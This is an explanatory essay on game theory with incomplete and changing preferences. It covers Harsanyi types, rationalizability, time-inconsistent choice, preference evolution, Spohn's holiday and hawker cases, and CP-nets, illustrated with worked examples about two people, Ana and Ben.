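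In Ana's game nothing gets deleted, so all four outcomes remain possible. This prediction is even weaker than equilibrium, though arguably better justified if Ana and Ben have no way to coordinate. If Ana decided to put a weight above 3/4 on money, deletion would remove her half day first and then Ben's option of staying home, leaving only full/market.

Kokkala and colleagues prove that refining preferences never adds rationalizable strategies, and they use another duopoly to show how many it can remove. Two firms choose quantities, the price is 2 minus the total quantity, each unit costs 1 to make, and both firms care about profit and sales. If nothing is known about how the firms weigh profit against sales, any quantity from 0 to 1 is rationalizable. If a unit of profit is worth at least α units of sales to each firm, the rationalizable quantities run from 1/6 to 2/3 when α is 2, and from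 0.3 to 0.4 when α is 10. As α grows, the range shrinks towards 1/3, which is what each firm would produce if it cared only about profit. A modeller can therefore make a fairly precise prediction here without knowing the exact weights.

A rationalizable strategy may be one that no completion would support. Suppose a player can choose A, B or C against an opponent who plays left or right, and has only these preferences and those that follow by transitivity:

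- A/right over A/left, and A/left over C/left
- B/left over B/right, and B/right over C/right

A is better than C against left but incomparable with C against right, and for B it is the other way around. Neither dominates C, so C survives. But any completion of these preferences must rank the outcome of playing B against left relative to that of playing C against left. If B's outcome ranks higher, B is better than C against both of the opponent's strategies. Otherwise, A is.

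Whether to keep C depends on why the ranking is incomplete. If the player has a complete ranking that the analyst doesn't fully know, the analyst can rule out C without learning more. If the player's own preferences are incomplete, Kokkala and colleagues allow the player to choose C. So a partial description of complete preferences can lead to different predictions than incomplete preferences do, even when both contain the same rankings.

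Hamel and Löhne argue that players can also have reasons to deviate other than reaching an outcome they prefer. In the following game, Row pays Column in apples and pears, listed in that order. Neither player has an exchange rate between the two fruits.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Row plays bottom | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Bottom/left is an equilibrium because Row, who gives Column a pear, would not prefer to give an apple, and Column would not prefer to receive one. But as long as Row plays bottom, Column can take a whole apple or a whole pear. If Row tosses a coin between top and bottom, Column can get at most half an apple and half a pear on average. Row does not prefer giving that mix to giving a pear, but Hamel and Löhne count the limit on what Column can take as a reason to deviate. They propose that players look for strategies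 whose worst cases can't be improved in this way.

Worst cases are harder to dismiss here than in ordinary games, because Column has no preference for left over right and might easily switch. The usual argument for ignoring them in equilibrium is that each player takes the other's strategy as given.

In ordinary zero-sum games the two approaches coincide, because equilibrium strategies also give the best guarantees. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable in these games, so each player can pick one without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind. Hamel and Löhne use the apples and pears to show that equilibrium strategies in Shapley's games are not always interchangeable, although Aumann believed they were. Top/left is an equilibrium, and so is the combination in which Row plays top with probability 1/4 and Column plays left with probability 3/4. But if Row always plays top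 and Column plays left with probability 3/4, Column gets only 3/4 of an apple on average and could get a whole one by always playing left.

Hamel and Löhne prove that every zero-sum game with several goods has at least one equilibrium in which both players use strategies whose worst cases cannot be improved. Their proof starts by adding up the goods with equal weights, although the players need not accept those weights. Requiring unimprovable worst cases rules out bottom/left, but many equilibria may remain, and the players may have no shared reason to expect any particular one.

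## Can uncertainty about a player's type stand in for a missing preference?

Ben can't predict Ana's hours because she has no exchange rate between money and free time. He would have much the same problem if she had one but he didn't know it. Game theorists have had a standard way to handle that kind of ignorance since the late 1960s, when the economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players don't know each other's preferences.

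### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, considers two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The price the first firm should charge depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this infinite regress was the basic reason theorists had made so little progress with incomplete information.

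His construction avoids the regress in four steps.

1. Treat everything the players don't know as ignorance about payoffs. If Ben doesn't know whether Ana is able to work a full day, the modeller always lets her work one, but gives her a terrible payoff for it in the cases where she isn't able to.
2. Combine everything a player privately knows, including their own utility function and their beliefs about the others, into a single description called their type.
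3. Assume that all the players start from the same probability distribution over combinations of types, called a common prior.
4. Begin the game with a lottery that draws the types according to this prior. Each player sees only their own type, and uses the prior to work out how likely the others' types are.

The players are now like card players who know the deck and their own hand but not the other hands. They know the rules of the game and lack only information about a chance move within it. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) calls this replacement the Harsanyi transformation.

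With a common prior, the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs doesn't have to be specified separately, because every belief in it follows from the prior. Suppose Ana cares mostly about money or mostly about free time, and Ben has heard a rumour about which it is. The prior gives a probability to each combination of Ana's preference and the rumour Ben heard.

| | Ben hears "money" | Ben hears "free time" |
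|---|---|---|
| Ana cares mostly about money | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ana cares mostly about free time | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Ben hears "money", he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Ana cares mostly about money. If she does care mostly about money, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he heard "money", and a 20 per cent chance that he heard "free time" and has the wrong idea about her. Ben can work out how likely she is to have these beliefs, Ana can work out how likely he is to think so, and every further level of beliefs about beliefs follows from the same four numbers.

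A common prior requires the players to agree about a great deal. If Ana thought such rumours were right 80 per cent of the time and Ben thought 60 per cent, no single table would produce both sets of beliefs. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* extends the theory to such cases but recommends a common prior unless there is a special reason not to use one.

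A strategy now specifies an action for each of a player's types. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type's action maximizes that type's expected utility, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* shows that these equilibria correspond to the Nash equilibria of the game that begins with the lottery.

Each type has a complete utility function, and players always know their own type. Later work usually keeps this assumption. In *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information* (2025), for example, players know the exact value of their own payoff parameter and are uncertain only about their opponents'. Harsanyi also describes a version of the model, suggested by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which each type is a separate player. All of these players choose strategies, and a lottery then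 decides which ones take part. Ben then faces many possible Anas, each of whom can rank all the outcomes.

### Ana and Ben with types

Let w again be Ana's weight on money. She knows w, but Ben thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both know which outcome follows from each combination of actions, so Ben is uncertain only about her tastes. Battigalli (2026), in *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, calls this private values.

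Let q be the probability that Ben goes to the market. Ana's expected utilities are

full day: 2w + q(1 + w)

half day: 3 − 2w − q(1 − w)

She prefers the full day when w is above (3 − 2q)/4. Ben thinks all values of w are equally likely, so he expects a full day with probability (1 + 2q)/4. He prefers the market if this probability is above 1/2, which happens when q is above 1/2, and he prefers to stay home when q is below 1/2. This leaves three equilibria.

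| Ben's chance of going to the market | Ana works a full day if | Resulting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | w is above 3/4 | half/home 3/4 of the time, full/home 1/4 |
| 1/2 | w is above 1/2 | each of the four outcomes 1/4 of the time |
| 1 | w is above 1/4 | full/market 3/4 of the time, half/market 1/4 |

When Ben always goes to the market, they end up at half/market a quarter of the time. Half/market is not a pure equilibrium of the game in which Ana's preferences are incomplete, because Ben would rather stay home if she works a half day. It occurs here because Ben doesn't know Ana's weight w. Going to the market gives him 1.75 on average and staying home gives him 1.25, so he goes, but he would stay home if he knew that w was below 1/4. In a Bayesian equilibrium, his action only has to be best on average over the types he might face.

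The two models are closer if we compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. The game with incomplete preferences also has a mixed equilibrium in which Ana works a full day with probability 3/4 and Ben always goes to the market. A modeller can reproduce every equilibrium of that game by choosing the distribution of w. For example, to get an equilibrium in which Ana works a full day 40 per cent of the time and Ben stays home, the modeller has Ben believe there is a 40 per cent chance that w is above 3/4.

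Ben's behaviour depends only on the median m of this distribution, the value that w is equally likely to be above or below. In equilibrium, he can always go to the market if m is at least 1/4, and always stay home if m is at most 3/4. If m is between those values, he can also go with probability (3 − 4m)/2. These probabilities are the same as if everyone knew that Ana's weight was m. A modeller who uses types therefore doesn't have to invent a weight for Ana, but does have to invent a distribution for Ben's beliefs about it.

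Types can therefore stand in for Ana's missing preference in Ben's decision. He needs a probability that she will work a full day, and it doesn't matter to him whether she has a preference he doesn't know or chooses without one.

The difference starts to matter if they play again tomorrow. Suppose Ben goes to the market and finds that Ana is working a half day. If she has a fixed weight and expected him to go, he learns that her weight is below 1/4, so he should stay home tomorrow. If she has no exchange rate, today's half day gives him no reason to expect another one.

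The models can also differ in a single play if Ana has a third option. Suppose she can choose between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6), where the first number is money and the second is free time. If Ben thinks she is equally likely to care only about money or only about free time, he will expect (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. Each type is choosing what it likes best. But if a single Ana with incomplete preferences tossed a coin between those two options, she would average 5 of each, which is worse on both counts than (6, 6). If she judges gambles by their averages, she shouldn't toss the coin, even though the result would look the same to Ben.

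### Comparing the models without a prior

In *Incomplete preferences or incomplete information?*, De Magistris (2024) compares the two models without choosing a prior. An incomplete ranking may describe either a player whose preferences have gaps or the part of a complete ranking that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In an auction, for example, it is common knowledge that a bidder would rather win at a low price than at a high one, but only the bidder knows whether they would rather win at a given price than lose.

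In De Magistris's form of rationalizability, unlike Kokkala and colleagues', players assign probabilities to their opponents' actions. A player rejects an action if, given those probabilities, they strictly prefer another. We again delete the actions that no belief could justify, round by round.

We can carry out a similar procedure with types. Each player knows which utility function from their multi-utility representation they have, but may hold any beliefs about the other players' types. De Magistris finds that the same actions survive both procedures. These are also the actions that survive under Harsanyi's approach if we collect the results from every possible chain of beliefs about beliefs, instead of deriving beliefs from one prior.

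The proof works because Ben can always find a type that explains what he expects Ana to do. If an action survives when her preferences are incomplete, some utility function and some belief would make it her best choice. Ben can suppose that she has that utility function and belief, since nothing restricts his beliefs about her type. A particular prior would restrict them, which is why the equilibria with a uniform prior are only a few of those in the game with incomplete preferences.

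*Essays in economic theory* (De Magistris, 2022), which contains an earlier version of the paper, gives an example that helps explain half/market. Row and Column each have three choices. Row wants to play top if Column plays left, middle if Column plays centre, and bottom if Column plays right. Column has two goals. Left can be a best choice for Column only if the weight on the first goal is at least 4/7, and right only if that weight is at most 1/2. Row has no reason to play bottom unless Column might play right.

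If everyone knew Column's weight, bottom/left could never occur, because any weight that allowed Column to play left would rule out right, and therefore bottom for Row. But if Row doesn't know the weight, Row can play bottom expecting right, only for Column to play left. Bottom/left is also possible if Column has no weight at all. As with half/market, one player acts reasonably on a guess about the other that turns out to be wrong.

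The equivalence does not always hold. Its proof in the thesis assumes that if a player prefers no other action to a given one, some utility function in their set makes that action best. This is true if the player also compares the action with coin tosses between the others, but it can fail if players compare only single actions, as they do in the thesis. In the earlier choice between (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3), for example, a player with incomplete preferences could choose (4, 4), but no type with a weight would.

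Types can express some knowledge that an incomplete ranking can't. One example is a private fact that affects other players' payoffs, such as a seller's knowledge that a car is defective. De Magistris gives another, in which everyone knows that a player ranks three outcomes either *a*, *b*, *c* or *c*, *b*, *a*. We can list these rankings as two types, but they disagree about every pair, so an incomplete ranking that keeps only what they agree on is empty and omits the fact that *b* is in the middle.

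### What types leave out

Even where the same actions survive, a player who lacks a preference differs from one who has a preference but keeps it private. Economists who design auctions and contracts rely on players having private information to report. The revelation principle, which De Magistris uses in a separate study of bargaining, implies that whatever the parties can achieve in equilibrium under some bargaining procedure, they can also achieve under one that gives them reason to report that information truthfully. But if Ben asked Ana for her weight on money, she would have none to report. If she said 0.4 to end the conversation, she wouldn't be hiding a different weight, and Ben would be wrong to think he had discovered her real one.

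A modeller who uses types also has to list all of them in advance. The list for Ana includes only people who trade money for free time at a constant rate. It leaves out an Ana who values her second hour of free time less than her first, and an Ana who judges an outcome by whichever of the two goods she has less of. If Ben gives such an Ana probability zero, updating by Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever she does. The modeller can add her to the list, but then needs a prior that covers her, and still can't list types that nobody foresaw.

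Kokkala and colleagues doubt that players could form the necessary probabilities. They argue that Ben would seem to need probabilities for Ana's complete preferences before he could assign probabilities to her actions, and if he has those, we may as well analyse the game as Bayesian. This seems too strong, because Ben could have noticed that Ana works a full day about three days in four. That would give him a probability without any theory of her preferences, though it wouldn't help him in a new situation.

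In *Strategic conversation*, Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides (2013) use types to analyse conversation, but then argue that types are not enough. They discuss a trial in which a prosecutor asked a man named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one, which falsely suggested that he hadn't. In their model, there is a probability p that Bronston is a type who likes to mislead people, and otherwise he prefers not to. If the prosecutor takes the reply as a "no", he gets −2 if Bronston is the misleading type and 2 if he isn't. If he doesn't take it as an answer, he gets 0. Taking it as a "no" is therefore worth 2 − 4p on average, so he should do so if p is below 1/2.

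But Bronston could have said "no". Once the prosecutor considers this, he should think it more likely that Bronston wants to mislead him, because a misleading type would avoid a direct answer. If p rises above 1/2, he should no longer take the reply as a "no". The theory gives one equilibrium for the game without the direct answer and another for the game with it. Asher and Lascarides object that it doesn't explain why the prosecutor started with the smaller game or what would make him move to the larger one.

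They therefore start from one partial description of a person's beliefs and preferences, and revise it when they get new evidence or think of an option they had overlooked. The description consists of statements such as "if the prosecutor will take the evasive reply as an answer, Bronston prefers it to refusing to answer", and can omit whatever the reasoner doesn't know. For example, Bronston may not know whether the prosecutor is gullible or sceptical. He can leave that question open instead of giving each possibility a probability, as he would have to with types. If he has to decide, he can fall back on general rules about how people normally behave.

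Asher and Lascarides think it matters little whether the statements have probabilities attached, and they accept Bayesian updating as one way to revise them. A partial description of someone's preferences doesn't show that the preferences themselves are incomplete, since Bronston may know exactly what he wants. The advantage of a partial description for someone like Ana is that we don't have to assume she has the preferences it leaves out.

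### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

A Bayesian could reply that Ana's gap is uncertainty about whether she would be happier with (4, 1) or (1, 3), much as someone may be unsure whether they would enjoy living abroad. Harsanyi's model allows players to be unsure of their own utility functions. If some part of a payoff is unknown to everyone, each player averages over its possible values. If Ana thinks her w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its average is 1/2.

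Averaging gives Ana the same complete ranking that a modeller gets by adding money and free time. If she averages, she behaves just like someone who has always known that she weighs the two equally. That makes it hard to explain why she took (4, 1) over (1, 3) on Monday and (1, 3) over (5, 1) on Tuesday. The first choice requires an average weight of at least 2/5 on money and the second requires at most 1/3, so she must have changed her mind about what she was likely to enjoy. This is plausible if she learned something between the two choices, but less so if she just had to pick twice.

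Averaging over tastes also requires a common unit for the utilities of different types, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply. Ana's choice doesn't depend on the unit if she knows her type, but it can if she doesn't. Suppose her weight on money is equally likely to be 1/5 or 4/5. One unit of free time is then worth either 4 units of money or 1/4 of a unit, which averages 2.125. If she measures utility in money, the 2 extra units of free time in (1, 3) are worth 4.25, more than the 3 extra units of money in (4, 1), so she chooses (1, 3). But one unit of money is also worth either 1/4 of a unit of free time or 4 units, which again averages 2.125. If she measures utility in free time, the 3 extra units of money are worth 6.375, more than the 2 extra units of free time, so she chooses (4, 1).

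Her probabilities are the same in both calculations, but she takes (1, 3) in one and (4, 1) in the other. To choose between them, she would have to decide how much a gain matters if she turns out to love money, compared with a gain if she turns out to love free time. Someone who can't compare money with free time may not be able to make that comparison either.

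## What can standard theory do when a player's preferences change?

Ana's preferences may also change. After a year in a full-time job, she might care more about money than she does now. In standard theory, each player has one set of preferences for the whole game, but economists have several ways to represent changes that a player can foresee.

### Basic and derived preferences

Many changes of preference need no special treatment. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who prefers fish to meat only because they believe that avoiding meat will lower their cholesterol. This is a derived preference, which follows from a belief and a more basic preference, here for good health. If the person learns that meat doesn't affect their cholesterol, they lose the preference for fish but still want to be healthy.

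Expected utility theory deals well with such changes. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, gives the example of a patient with a 50 per cent chance of having a serious disease. The numbers below are the patient's utilities.

| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 2 | −2 |
| No treatment | −10 | 2 |

The treatment averages 0 and no treatment averages −4, so the patient prefers the treatment. A harmless test has a 25 per cent chance of confirming the disease, a 25 per cent chance of ruling it out and a 50 per cent chance of being inconclusive. If it rules the disease out, the patient will switch to preferring no treatment. The utilities in the table stay the same, and the patient can allow for the possible switch in advance. A clear result leads to a utility of 2 and an inconclusive one to an average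 of 0, so taking the test raises the patient's average utility from 0 to 1.

Basic preferences can change too. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a smoker who decides that a peaceful, healthy life matters more than smoking. The smoker still craves cigarettes at first, but after some months comes to dislike them without learning anything new about them.

New information can also change basic preferences. Someone whose friend dies in a car crash may come to hate driving, even if they consider it no more dangerous than they did before. The new preference doesn't follow from their old basic preferences and the news, so it isn't a derived preference.

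In 1977, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that their field can explain behavior without assuming that basic preferences change. Someone who liked shoulder pads in the 1980s and dislikes them now may have wanted to look fashionable all along, and only the clothes that achieve this have changed. This explains fashion well, but for the smoker, an economist would have to invent some underlying good that cigarettes used to provide and no longer do. Giving up nicotine affects the brain, so it seems simpler to say that the smoker's tastes changed.

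### A person as a series of selves

According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions usually mean that people seem to change their minds over time, for example by procrastinating. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that people can do this even when everything turns out as they expected.

Suppose a task will cost Ben 3 tomorrow and pay him 5 the day after, and that he counts everything after the present day at half its value. Today, doing the task is worth

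½ × (−3) + ½ × 5 = 1

Tomorrow, the cost will be in the present and will count in full, so doing the task will be worth

−3 + ½ × 5 = −0.5

Ben therefore plans to do the task and then doesn't do it.

The conflict arises because Ben discounts events by how far away they are. By contrast, Strotz noted, if you value champagne on a particular date because it is your birthday, you have no reason to change your plans as the date approaches. He showed that plans based on distance stay consistent if the weight on something t days away is kᵗ for some constant k, because each passing day then multiplies the weights on all future events by the same amount. For example, if each day of delay halved the value of an event, the task would be worth −0.25 to Ben today and −0.5 tomorrow, and he would never plan to do it. Strotz thought that most people start out giving too much weight to the near future and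 learn to plan consistently from their parents and social pressure.

Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers, the oldest of whom controls the income from an estate until he dies and the next takes over. He didn't analyse this as a game. Spohn credits that step to Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, who in 1973 treated each self as a separate player with its own utility function and proposed that the selves should play a Nash equilibrium.

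Economists call Ben naive if he expects to carry out his plan and sophisticated if he predicts that he won't. A sophisticated Ben can precommit, for instance by arranging to pay a fine tomorrow if he skips the task. Any fine above 0.5 will make him do it, so he will never have to pay. He would pay up to 1 today for such an arrangement, and up to 0.5 tomorrow to get out of it. Strotz expected such regret, since otherwise there would be no point in precommitting. He precommitted himself by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by being paid sooner.

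If Ben can't precommit, he can choose the best plan among those he will carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Suppose he can also do the task today, with a payoff of −2 today and 5 tomorrow. This is worth −2 + ½ × 5 = 0.5 to him now. If Ben is naive, he waits because he thinks doing the task tomorrow is worth 1, and then he never does it. If he is sophisticated, he foresees this and does the task today.

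Consistent planning is backward induction applied to a single person, so it runs into the same trouble if that person's preferences are incomplete.

Ben might also stick to his plan, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Spohn points out that this requires the selves to be one person, because if they were separate players, one couldn't decide for another. The game between selves is a poor model of Ben if he can keep his resolutions, but if he can't, relying on them is another way of being naive.

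### Keeping options open

Strotz thought people don't precommit more often mainly because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose Ben's task will cost either 3 or 6 tomorrow, with equal probability, and he will learn which in the morning. Without precommitment, he will skip it in both cases. Forcing himself to do it either way is worth 1 today if the cost is 3 and −0.5 if it is 6, an average of 0.25. A fine of 0.6 for skipping is worth more, an average of 0.35, because he will do the task if it costs 3 and pay the fine if it costs 6.

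*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who are uncertain about their future tastes. They first choose a menu (a set of options) and later choose one option from it. Ahn and Sarver (2021) give the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner and so prefers a menu with both.

Someone who knows her future taste values a menu only for the option she will pick, so a menu with both dishes is worth no more to her than the better of the two alone. Kreps allows the larger menu to be strictly better than either dish alone. He assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of menus and never ranks a menu below a smaller version of it. He also assumes that if adding steak to a menu brings no benefit, adding it after other dishes have joined the menu brings none either. When there are finitely many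 options, such a person ranks menus as if she gave each one the value

probability of taste 1 × utility of the best option under taste 1 + probability of taste 2 × utility of the best option under taste 2 + …

Suppose the diner is equally likely to want salad or steak. Salad is worth 2 to her if she wants salad, steak is worth 6 if she wants steak, and a dish she doesn't want is worth nothing. A menu with only salad is then worth 1, one with only steak is worth 3, and one with both is worth 4.

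We would get the same three values if she had a 75 per cent chance of wanting steak and either dish were worth 4 when she wanted it. Her ranking of menus therefore doesn't reveal whether she expects to want steak often or to want it very much. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) separates the two by also looking at how her choice of menu depends on outside circumstances. Ahn and Sarver use her later choices. If she anticipates her tastes correctly and orders steak on half the evenings when both dishes are available, her probability of wanting it is one half.

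Ahn and Sarver also describe people who overlook some of their future tastes. For example, a diner might see no benefit in adding steak to the menu, and then order it.

Kreps assumes that a larger menu is never worse, which rules out Ben's precommitment. A sophisticated Ben would rather have to do the task than have the option to skip it. The diner has no conflict with her later self, since she wants that self to have whichever dish she turns out to like. An observer can therefore learn something about how people expect their tastes to change from whether they want more options or fewer.

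Someone who puts off a choice until she knows her own taste can still have a complete ranking of menus. But the gaps in Ana's preferences would remain a problem in Kreps's model if she also couldn't rank some menus, for example if she couldn't say whether keeping both jobs open for a month was worth a day's pay.

### Which preferences survive?

Preferences can also change across a population over time, as people with some preferences leave more descendants or imitators than others. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed a way to study this in 1992. In their approach, people choose according to their own utilities, but a preference spreads if the people who have it get higher material payoffs than others, such as more money or more children.

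People who care only about their material payoff can fail to come out ahead because of how others react to them. In the earlier example, two firms face a price of 2 minus their total output and pay 1 to make each unit. Suppose the first firm comes to value each unit it sells as much as an extra 0.25 of profit.

| | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
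| Both care only about profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| First also values sales, and the second knows it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| First also values sales, but the second doesn't know it | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.095 |

If the second firm knows about this taste, it expects the first firm to produce a lot and so cuts its own output. The first firm then makes more profit than it would if it cared only about profit. The taste works like a precommitment, but only if the second firm knows about it.

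If both firms can develop this taste and can observe it in each other, selection favours firms that value a unit of sales at 0.2 of a unit of profit. Neither firm can then make more profit by having a weaker or stronger taste for sales. Each firm produces 0.4 and makes a profit of 0.08, which is less than it would make if neither cared about sales.

In a 2007 paper, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed any preferences over outcomes to arise, and reached a different conclusion. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher material payoff if everyone used it. This is because newcomers who are indifferent between all outcomes can invade an inefficient population. Their indifference makes them willing to act like the old population when they meet it and to cooperate when they meet each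 other. In the duopoly, they could produce 0.4 against the old firms, earning 0.08, and 0.25 against each other, earning 0.125.

When players can't observe each other's preferences, a new preference doesn't change how others act. A player who has it can do no better than choose the action with the highest material payoff against what others already do. Dekel and his co-authors found that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. They also found that an equilibrium is stable if every deviation from it strictly lowers the deviator's material payoff, even if the equilibrium is inefficient. But some of these inefficient equilibria stop being stable if players have even a small chance of observing each other's preferences.

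Which preferences evolve also depends on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from the literature that evolution favours material self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that people with a rare new preference almost never meet each other. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies people who choose their partners, and finds that two kinds of preferences can prevail. Both support efficient outcomes and protect people from exploitation. If people can't observe each other's preferences, only one kind keeps its advantage. It combines a concern for efficiency with favouring one's own group, which gives people a stronger reason to seek out partners like themselves.

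These models help explain why players might have one utility function rather than another. They explain little about someone like Ana, because each player in them has a complete ranking that stays fixed during the game, and only the share of players with each ranking changes.

### Spohn's holiday and hawkers

Spohn argues that the models of multiple selves leave out something people need to know when they expect their own preferences to change. In his first case, you are reading a travel brochure late in the evening and want to take a €3,000 holiday. You can resolve now to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether you still want to go. In his second case, you are about to walk down a street where hawkers sell cheap, ornate goods. You could bargain the price down to €5, but you don't think the goods are worth even that. You can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk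 being talked into buying something.

Both cases have the same decision tree. The numbers are utilities according to your present preference.

```
Now
├── settle the matter ── follow your present preference: 1
└── leave it open
    ├── 50%: your preference lasts ── follow it: 1
    └── 50%: your preference reverses ── act against your present one: 0
```

Settling the matter is worth 1 by your present preference, and leaving it open is worth 0.5. A sophisticated planner who goes by present preferences would therefore resolve to book the holiday and ignore the hawkers. But many people would think it wiser to put off deciding about the holiday. Spohn argues that it is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, and that no rule based on the tree alone can do so. He doesn't claim that either case has an objectively right answer.

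Spohn's similar pair of cases about beliefs is less convincing. The first is the patient's test. In the second, a traveller knows that a train leaves at either 8 or 11 o'clock, and may forget one of the two times overnight unless he writes both down. Spohn gives both cases the same tree and utilities, with −10 for missing the train and −2 for a three-hour wait. The patient should take the test, but the traveller should write the times down.

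However, the probabilities in Spohn's tree imply that anyone who becomes certain is right. This is reasonable for a reliable test, but the traveller could forget the 8 o'clock departure even if the train leaves at 8. If what he forgets is unrelated to when the train leaves, not writing the times down is worth −1 on average, while writing them down is worth 0. Taking the test was worth 1, and refusing it was worth 0. Standard theory can therefore distinguish the two cases by how often the person's later beliefs will be true.

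A defender of the standard theory can try the same reply for the holiday. Perhaps tonight's excitement is a poor guide to how much you would enjoy the trip, and you will judge better in the morning. Suppose your excitement is equally likely to last or fade, and the trip is worth 1 if it lasts, −1 if it fades, and staying at home is worth 0. Booking either way averages 0 and waiting averages 0.5, so you should wait. By contrast, you learn nothing from the hawkers about how much you would enjoy their goods. If buying something is worth −1 whether or not they persuade you, and they have an even chance of persuading you, then listening to them averages −0.5 and ignoring them is worth 0.

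Spohn admits that a more detailed tree can often separate such cases, but he expects that someone could always construct a new pair with the same problem. The reply works well when the later preference is a better or worse judgment about something already settled, but not when the hawkers would really change your taste, so that you would enjoy the ornament for years. Even then, you might not want them to change it.

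Cadilhac and colleagues think Spohn's trees can't express a preference about what kind of person to be, because they assign utilities only to final results. For example, you may want to avoid being impulsive, which could mean waiting in the first case and ignoring the hawkers in the second. But only one path leads to each final result, so the result's utility can include the value of anything that happens along the way. Suppose acting on impulse lowers your utility by 0.6. Resolving tonight to book the holiday is then worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 for waiting. Listening to the hawkers is worth 0.2, because you have a 50 per cent chance of acting on impulse, and ignoring them is still worth 1.

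The tree can therefore represent the preference, but the modeller has to know which choices you would count as impulsive. Cadilhac and colleagues prefer to work from a partial description of preferences, which doesn't require a full tree and can handle options that nobody foresaw.

Spohn's own solution is to add your opinion of the changes themselves. In *Strategic Rationality*, he argues that when you deliberate about the future, you need to rank the decision situations you might end up in as superior or inferior. You are usually better placed to decide after learning something, and worse placed after forgetting something or while someone is trying to seduce you. But people can differ about this, and someone might trust their rare moments of excitement more than their usual sober judgment. Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, develops this idea into a decision rule that accounts for how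 favourable you consider each possible change.

This seems closer to how people think about the holiday and the hawkers. But the rule requires a ranking of the person's possible future states of mind, and that ranking may have gaps too. Someone deciding whether to have children may not be able to say whether they would judge better as a parent or as they are now.

### Choosing for a changed self

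In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't know what being a parent is like until they are one, and that becoming a parent may change what they care about most. She concluded that they can't assign a reliable utility to having a child by imagining it, and she didn't think statistics about other parents were specific enough to help. Paul suggested that they ask instead whether they want to discover what that life is like. Other philosophers replied that people care about more than how their lives feel, and can have views in advance about other things, such as their moral duties. This reply helps people who can decide on those grounds alone, but Paul thought the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh such concerns.

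Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Ana does have an exchange rate, with a weight of 1/5 on money and 4/5 on free time. She is choosing between a job that gives her (4, 1), with money first, and one that gives her (1, 3). The first job would raise her weight on money to 4/5, and the second would leave her weights unchanged.

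| | Value to Ana now | Value to Ana later |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job with (4, 1) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Take the job with (1, 3) | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Whichever job she takes, she will later be glad she took it, so asking which choice she would regret doesn't help her. If her present and later selves count equally, the first job averages 2.5 and the second 2.6, so she should take the second. If her later self gets more than 5/9 of the weight, she should take the first.

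Like averaging over possible tastes, Pettigrew's method requires a common scale for utilities. If we doubled the money-loving Ana's utilities, the first job would have the higher average even with equal weights. Strotz had noticed the same difficulty, and likened it to comparing utilities between different people. As a practical matter, he suggested trusting people's decisions about periods that start a couple of years in the future. This is good advice for Ben, who gives too much weight to whatever is about to happen, but it doesn't help Ana, because her two selves would still disagree about the jobs if both started two years from now.

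## How does conversation make a partial preference more specific?

People often settle smaller preferences by talking. Two colleagues who want to meet next week may start with no favourite day and agree on one a minute later. In *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2011) object that classical game theory needs complete, numerical preferences from the beginning, while people in conversation are still learning about their options, each other's preferences and even their own. They propose keeping a partial description of what each speaker wants and updating it after every utterance.

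Such a description has to allow for gaps and for preferences that depend on other preferences. Cadilhac and colleagues use CP-nets (conditional preference networks), which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) developed in *CP-nets* for software that helps people choose products, because few customers have the patience to rank or score every product.

### Comparing outcomes one change at a time

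A CP-net describes each outcome by the values of several variables. Suppose someone is flying from Paris to Hong Kong and would rather travel by day than overnight. They prefer a stop if they fly by day, but a nonstop flight if they fly overnight. The net has one variable for the time of travel and one for stops, with an arrow from time to stops because the preference about stops depends on the time of travel. Each variable has a conditional preference table, and the two tables contain three statements in total.

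| Variable | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Time | None | Day over night |
| Stops | Flying by day | A stop over nonstop |
| Stops | Flying at night | Nonstop over a stop |

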